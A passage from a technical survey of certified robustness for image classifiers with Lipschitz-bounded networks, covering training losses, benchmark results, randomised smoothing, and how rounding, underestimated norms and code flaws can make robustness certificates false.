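When a rival class scores below the true class but is not yet far enough away, EMMA raises its logit to equal the true class's logit, f_y. The loss then keeps increasing the rival's distance without treating the image as badly misclassified. If the rival is ahead, EMMA adds nothing to its logit, and training first corrects the prediction. The optimiser must treat the certified distance as a fixed number. Otherwise it would differentiate the adjusted rival logit as f_y, and the rival would drop out of the gradient.

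Replacing GloRo's earlier loss with EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 20 times as many classes.

*Logit annealing*, which *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced together with BRONet, gives less weight during training to images whose margins are already well above the target. According to Brau and colleagues, this leaves more of the network's capacity for images that are not yet certified.

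### What the networks achieve

Each cell in the table below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified robust accuracy at 36/255. The LiResNet figures come from the 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues, and the others from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues. The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
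|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 49 million | no | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68–75 million | no | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 | 42.5 / 32.0 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 |
| LiResNet, 2023 | 49 million | yes | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
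| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 / 49.1 | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | yes | 88.2 / 79.2 | 62.1 / 51.2 | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 | – |

On CIFAR-10, training with generated images raises certified accuracy more than the choice of network does. At similar sizes and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's. Making LipNeXt four times larger adds 2.0 points, and training the larger network with generated images adds another 6.0. The LipNeXt paper lists seven kinds of Lipschitz layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. Their certified accuracies range only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

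Small differences between papers' results are weak evidence that one design is better than another. For Tiny-ImageNet, the LipNeXt paper lists an 83-million-parameter LiResNet at 26.2%, although the smaller LiResNet in the table had reached 30.6% three years earlier. Training settings may account for much of this difference.

The ranking also changes with the radius. At 108/255, an AOL network certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images, more than either LipNeXt trained without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%. The larger of these two LipNeXts certifies 43.3%, less than the smaller one's 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a large network's certified accuracy on new images falls because the training set is too small. Trained with generated images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8%.

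More generated data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. They also report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. According to a fitted trend, this accuracy would level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations.

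The ImageNet results below use separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51 or 86 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++, 2024 | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
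| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The two papers by Hu and colleagues give different sizes for LiResNet. The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is only half a point higher. Its ordinary accuracy is 4.7 points higher.

Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by up to 36 of its 255 steps. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, each value can change by only about a tenth of a step, or about two thirds of a step at a radius of 1.

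Width helped more than depth when Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXts on 400 ImageNet classes. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, deepening it from 8 to 64 layers raised that accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and going to 128 layers did not raise it further.

### Why is there still a gap?

A conflict between accuracy and robustness may explain the lost accuracy. The results for different values of L show this conflict in the networks that researchers can train today, but it does not seem to be inherent in the data at the usual radii. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) points out that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a perfect certified classifier to exist in principle, though a network may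 not be able to learn one from the available images. ImageNet also contains wrong labels and pictures of several objects, which make it hard to assign one stable label.

Restricted networks may also lose accuracy because they have too little capacity. Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it without requiring smoothness, where d is the number of inputs (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The gains from larger LipNeXts fit this explanation, but extra layers help only if the network can be trained to use them. In the 2023 experiments, doubling an ordinary convolutional network from 6 to 12 blocks reduced its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.0% to 59.2%, and training failed to converge with 18 blocks. Increasing LiResNet from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. Its residual blocks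 are linear, so one can compute the norm of each whole block instead of adding 1 to the norm of its inner part.

Leino identifies a further limit that remains even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. For example, the two-class score max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. The point (0.8, 0.8) has a score of 0.8 but is 1.13 from the boundary. The points at distance ε from the corner lie on an arc, which a piecewise linear function cannot match exactly because its level curves are made of straight segments.

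The loss can be greater in higher dimensions. Where d perpendicular faces meet at a corner in d dimensions, a score whose level surfaces run parallel to the faces cannot certify radius ε anywhere inside the cube of side ε just outside the corner. Only the points within ε of the corner are actually too close to the boundary, and they fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

More hidden units can round off the corner. Leino trained networks on artificial two-dimensional data placed around such a corner. Two units were enough to represent the ideal boundary, but training needed 200 to certify nearly all the data. That number is not a theoretical minimum. In two dimensions, the maximum of five linear functions certifies at least 98% of the true distance if their gradients have length 1 and directions spaced evenly from one axis to the other.

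Leino proposes smooth activations as a remedy, and proves that Lipschitz certificates can be exact for every decision boundary if the score can be any Lipschitz function. But certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen from about 60% to 81.7% with piecewise linear units. LipNeXt is a partial exception, because it also computes Euclidean lengths near its output. Data and capacity therefore explain more of the earlier gap than piecewise linearity does. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap is due to corners.

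### Does it matter whether the constant is 1?

Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 does no harm in a finished network, because scaling all the logits leaves the certified radii unchanged. But it can affect training with cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by L has the same effect as dividing the temperature by L.

In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue that small constants can make decision boundaries too smooth. On artificial data forming two interleaved half-moons, GloRo's certified accuracy fell even at a radius that a perfect classifier could certify, while their own loss function kept it at 100%.

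For two classes, their calibrated loss divides the score by its Lipschitz constant K and by

σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The logistic function, which turns the score into a probability, then gives 1 − p for a score of εK. During training, the loss also subtracts a margin offset. A smaller p makes the loss steeper and allows fewer images inside the margin. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, σ is 0.109, so the rescaled score has a Lipschitz constant of about 9.2 for any K.

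This loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.6% to 64.2% for a SOC network and from 64.4% to 65.9% for a CPL network, with similar or better ordinary accuracy. It brought no gain for SLL, whose original loss already had comparable properties. Two of the networks trained with this loss had constants of 709 and 72 before rescaling but nearly equal certified accuracies of 61.3% and 61.4%, so the size of the constant matters little once the loss accounts for it.

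Chiron and colleagues show why rescaling a network after training is not enough. They look for a calibrated network, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Multiplying the logits of a trained 1-Lipschitz network by 1.85 gave the best calibration, but among networks trained with different Lipschitz constants L, the best had L near 32. Unlike rescaling, training with a different constant can move the decision boundary.

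The LiST method adjusts the Lipschitz constant L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so L decreases. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

However, good calibration does not maximise certified accuracy. The resulting network classified 86.6% of images correctly but certified only 34.5% at a radius of 36/255. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss lowered accuracy to 76.9% but raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, and calibration remained good. In principle, a designer can keep L = 1 without losing anything, but only by tuning the temperature and offset.

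### Smoothing and verification as alternatives

Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, is also a Lipschitz method, as Brau and colleagues show. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common answers. Applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, to a class's probability gives a function of the image with constant at most 1/σ. The radius is therefore

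(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. This guarantee holds for any underlying network, but a program can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. Certifying one image with a 0.1% chance of error takes about 100,000 evaluations of the network, so researchers often test the method on only 500 ImageNet images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one evaluation per image, and its guarantee is deterministic.

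Smoothing has had the advantage in accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it certified more ImageNet images than LiResNet at the same radius. Leino suggests this may be partly because the noise rounds off the corners of the decision boundary.

Verifying an ordinary network can give a deterministic guarantee without changing the network, but it does not make the network more robust. It can also be slow. COLT, the most accurate method in the comparison with SortNet at a max-norm radius of 2/255, took more than a day to verify the CIFAR-10 test set. Its certified accuracy of 60.5% is not directly comparable with the Euclidean figures.

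Smoothing can also certify transformers, because it uses only their predictions. In 2023, Hu and colleagues tried transformers with Lipschitz forms of attention, but none matched LiResNet's certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues still know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

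## Can a certificate be wrong although the theorem is right?

A certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is right. Brau and colleagues' theorem assumes real numbers and a known Lipschitz constant, but a certifier is a program that works with rounded numbers, may divide by a constant that is too small, and may contain bugs. Researchers have produced false certificates through both rounding and faulty code. In the worst of these cases, a published certifier reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy on MNIST, although attacks within the certified radius fooled the network on most of the test images.

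### Norms that approach from below

Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

A classifier with logits x₁ and 0.95x₂ has a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.95, so L = 1. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, and this L gives the correct certified radius, 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, slightly less than the true distance to the boundary, 0.725. Suppose power iteration starts from (0.01, 1), almost at right angles to the direction the matrix stretches most.

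| Rounds | Estimate of L | Radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9500 | 0.744 |
| 30 | 0.9523 | 0.743 |
| 40 | 0.9637 | 0.734 |
| 50 | 0.9873 | 0.716 |
| 60 | 0.9979 | 0.709 |

For at least the first 40 rounds, the radius exceeds the true distance and the certificate is false. The estimate rises by only 0.00004 in the first ten rounds, so a program that stops when the estimate barely changes would stop far too early.

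Fewer than 1% of random directions in the plane are this unlucky. But in a layer with 10,000 inputs, a random vector's component in any given direction is typically only about a hundredth of the vector's length. The survey *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) describes a burn-in period of about log √(2n) steps before the method starts to make progress on an n × n matrix, or about six steps for 150,528 inputs.

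Close singular values slow the method down, but they also limit the error in a single layer, because the estimate here cannot fall below 0.95. The error compounds with depth, so if the estimates for ten layers are each 5% too low, the certified radius is 67% too large.

Gram iteration bounds the spectral norm from above, so one can stop at any step without overstating the radius. Its first five values for this matrix are 1.379, 1.161, 1.066, 1.023 and 1.006, and the radius rises towards 0.707 as they fall. Delattre and colleagues rescale the matrix at each step to prevent overflow, and they stress that the program must undo this scaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

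Another option is a randomised error bound, such as the formula from Tsuzuku and colleagues that turns the last two values of power iteration into an upper bound. For one random start, their theorem guarantees that this bound holds with a probability of only about 20%. From the unlucky start above, the formula gives about 0.953 after ten rounds, which is still below 1. Taking the largest bound from 128 random starts reduces the chance of failure to less than 10⁻¹².

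*On the Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (2025) describes a simpler bound that needs no iteration. The matrix A is multiplied by a vector X of independent standard normal numbers, and the bound is θ‖AX‖, where θ is a chosen factor. The length ‖AX‖ is at least the spectral norm of A times the absolute value of one standard normal number, so the bound fails only if that value is below 1/θ. Reducing the risk of failure to 1% takes a θ of about 80 with one vector, but θ = 2 is enough when the largest ‖AX‖ from five vectors is used. The bound is still loose for large matrices with many similar singular values, because ‖AX‖ is then close to the Frobenius norm.

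### Rounding in the network

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so a single operation can be off by about one part in 17 million. These errors add up over thousands of operations per unit. Murray points out that rounding also breaks an assumption of the theorem. It can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs is not a Lipschitz function.

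Certificates usually have some slack, because the Lipschitz bound is larger than the true constant, but Murray found that this slack does not always absorb the rounding. The test used a certifier that computes in exact fractions, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had proved correct for networks that run in exact arithmetic, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. For each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a search found 30 certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified radius. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic they reached 9 × 10⁻³.

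Murray found no false certificate for a test image on these three networks at the radii people use, from 0.141 to 0.3. But an attacker who chooses the weights can cause false certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and they change only biases, which do not affect the Lipschitz bound. In float32, however, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. After a million is added and subtracted, 0.29 and 0.31 both become 0.3125, so a lead of 0.02 becomes a tie.

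The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples.

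### A condition that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because Lε goes to zero as ε does, but the rounding error does not. Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E_x bound the rounding error in the margin at the image x, and let E_ball bound it at every input within ε of x. The argument has three steps.

1. At a perturbed input, the computed margin is at least the exact margin minus E_ball.
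2. The exact margin there is at least the exact margin at x minus L_j ε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E_x.

The prediction is therefore stable if, for every rival j,

computed margin at x − L_j ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

The program computes the error terms layer by layer, from first to last. If D bounds the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers new rounding and grows with the number of inputs to the layer and with the largest values that can reach it. The program also checks at each layer that no number can overflow.

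With this condition, Murray's certifier rejected every known counterexample. The table shows certified robust accuracy in float32 with and without the correction. HIGGS is a two-class particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Radius | No rounding terms | Corrected | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
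| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The measurements come from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the results. The measured error then replaces part of the worst-case calculation.

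Without measurements, CIFAR-10 loses 19 points and 62-class EMNIST loses less than one, although their networks have the same hidden layers. The inputs explain the difference, because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowance Lε grows with the radius. The average CIFAR-10 input vector is about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of these networks loses points to the correction, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier certifies no inputs.

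Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can also make a certificate wrong. Murray cites Jin and colleagues (2024), who found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had enlarged. Exact fractions avoid this, but computing the CIFAR-10 network's norms with them takes tens of hours. Murray instead runs the matrix products of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds the rounding error of each product, and adds that bound to the result. The computation takes 19.5 seconds, and its bounds agree with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

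### Mistakes in the code

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws when they examined the published implementation of GloRo, the training method with a "not certified" class.

The most serious flaw affects networks with small weights. In each round of power iteration, the code divides the vector by its length plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. If the weights are so small that the constant is no longer negligible, the vector shrinks each round and the estimated norm is too low. The first published code for SLL layers had a similar flaw.

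To demonstrate the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then rescaled consecutive layers by factors that cancel, which changes neither the network's predictions nor its true Lipschitz constants. After this change, the certifier reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Networks trained for certification had reached only about 63% at this radius, which was already a reason to doubt the result.

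The code also mishandles ties. When selecting the strongest rival, it should exclude only the predicted class, but it excludes every class whose logit equals the highest one. In the example network, all three logits are 0 at the origin, so the code would find no rivals there and certify class 1 at any radius, although even the smallest step straight up changes the prediction to class 2. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for images whose logits are all zero.

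The remaining flaw is a rounding error inside the certifier. When a network's weights are extremely small, the certifier computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and therefore certifies every input.

Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. The programmer specifies what each part of the program must guarantee, and the checker accepts the program only if it can prove those guarantees. The certifier uses Gram iteration, fractions of any length and a square-root routine that approaches the true root from above. During the iteration, it cuts long fractions to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms.

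On normally trained networks, the verified certifier gave a certified robust accuracy only 0.01 points below the GloRo code's on MNIST and 0.22 points below it on CIFAR-10, so the flaws cast little doubt on GloRo's published results. They matter most when someone else supplies the weights or the inputs.

No one has yet verified a program that handles both biases and rounding. Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct, but only for fully connected ReLU networks that have no biases and run in exact arithmetic. A proof checker has confirmed Murray's theory, which allows for biases and rounding, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

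### Matrices that are only nearly orthogonal

The stored weights of a 1-Lipschitz network satisfy the constraints of its design only approximately. Spectral normalisation often divides a weight matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its spectral norm, which leaves the actual norm slightly above 1. LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices with a truncated series and restores their orthogonality once per epoch.

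Hu and colleagues also trained a LipNeXt without this restoring step, and report that it certified 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, compared with 73.2% with the step. When a network's matrices have drifted, such a figure is a guarantee only if someone has measured their norms. If the norms of 64 matrices each drifted by 0.1%, the radius could be 6.6% too large.

Low precision has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. This format rounds a rotation matrix's entries of 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.6016 and 0.8008, which raises the matrix's norm from 1 to 1.0016. If each of the 64 matrices in a 32-block LipNeXt stretched its input by that much, a radius based on L = 1 would be about 10% too large. Rounding can also shrink a matrix, so the real error may be much smaller.

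The weights are easy to handle, because after training one can bound the norm of every stored matrix by Gram iteration and divide the radius by the product of these bounds. This takes little computation compared with training a billion parameters.

Rounding errors that occur while the network runs are harder to cover. Murray's certifier rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. In bfloat16, it would reject layers with 256 or more inputs, and the billion-parameter LipNeXt has 4,096 channels. Running the same weights in float32 would reduce this product to about 0.0002. But LipNeXt's final pooling step takes square roots, which introduce rounding errors that Murray's theory does not yet cover. Many processors also reduce the error by adding 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, but Murray leaves modelling this to future work.

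### What to ask before trusting a certificate

- **Where do the norms come from?** They should come from a method that cannot underestimate them, applied to the final stored weights and to the padding that the network really uses. If the method is randomised, its stated risk of failure should cover all layers together.
- **Which arithmetic does the guarantee cover?** The network in use has to run in the same one. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces very small float32 results with zero, which the standard error model does not allow for. A version of the theory with larger error terms does.
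- **Has anyone attacked the certified inputs within their radii?** One success disproves a certificate. Failure proves nothing, but this test exposed the 98.42% network.
- **Do the radii survive harmless changes?** In a ReLU network without biases, dividing one layer by 1,024 and multiplying the next by 1,024 should leave every radius as it was. An input with tied top logits should get a radius of 0.
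- **Who chose the weights?** For networks that Murray and Tobler's team trained normally, the errors they found were small at the usual radii. A downloaded network may have weights that someone chose to mislead the certifier, and high accuracy on test images does not rule this out.
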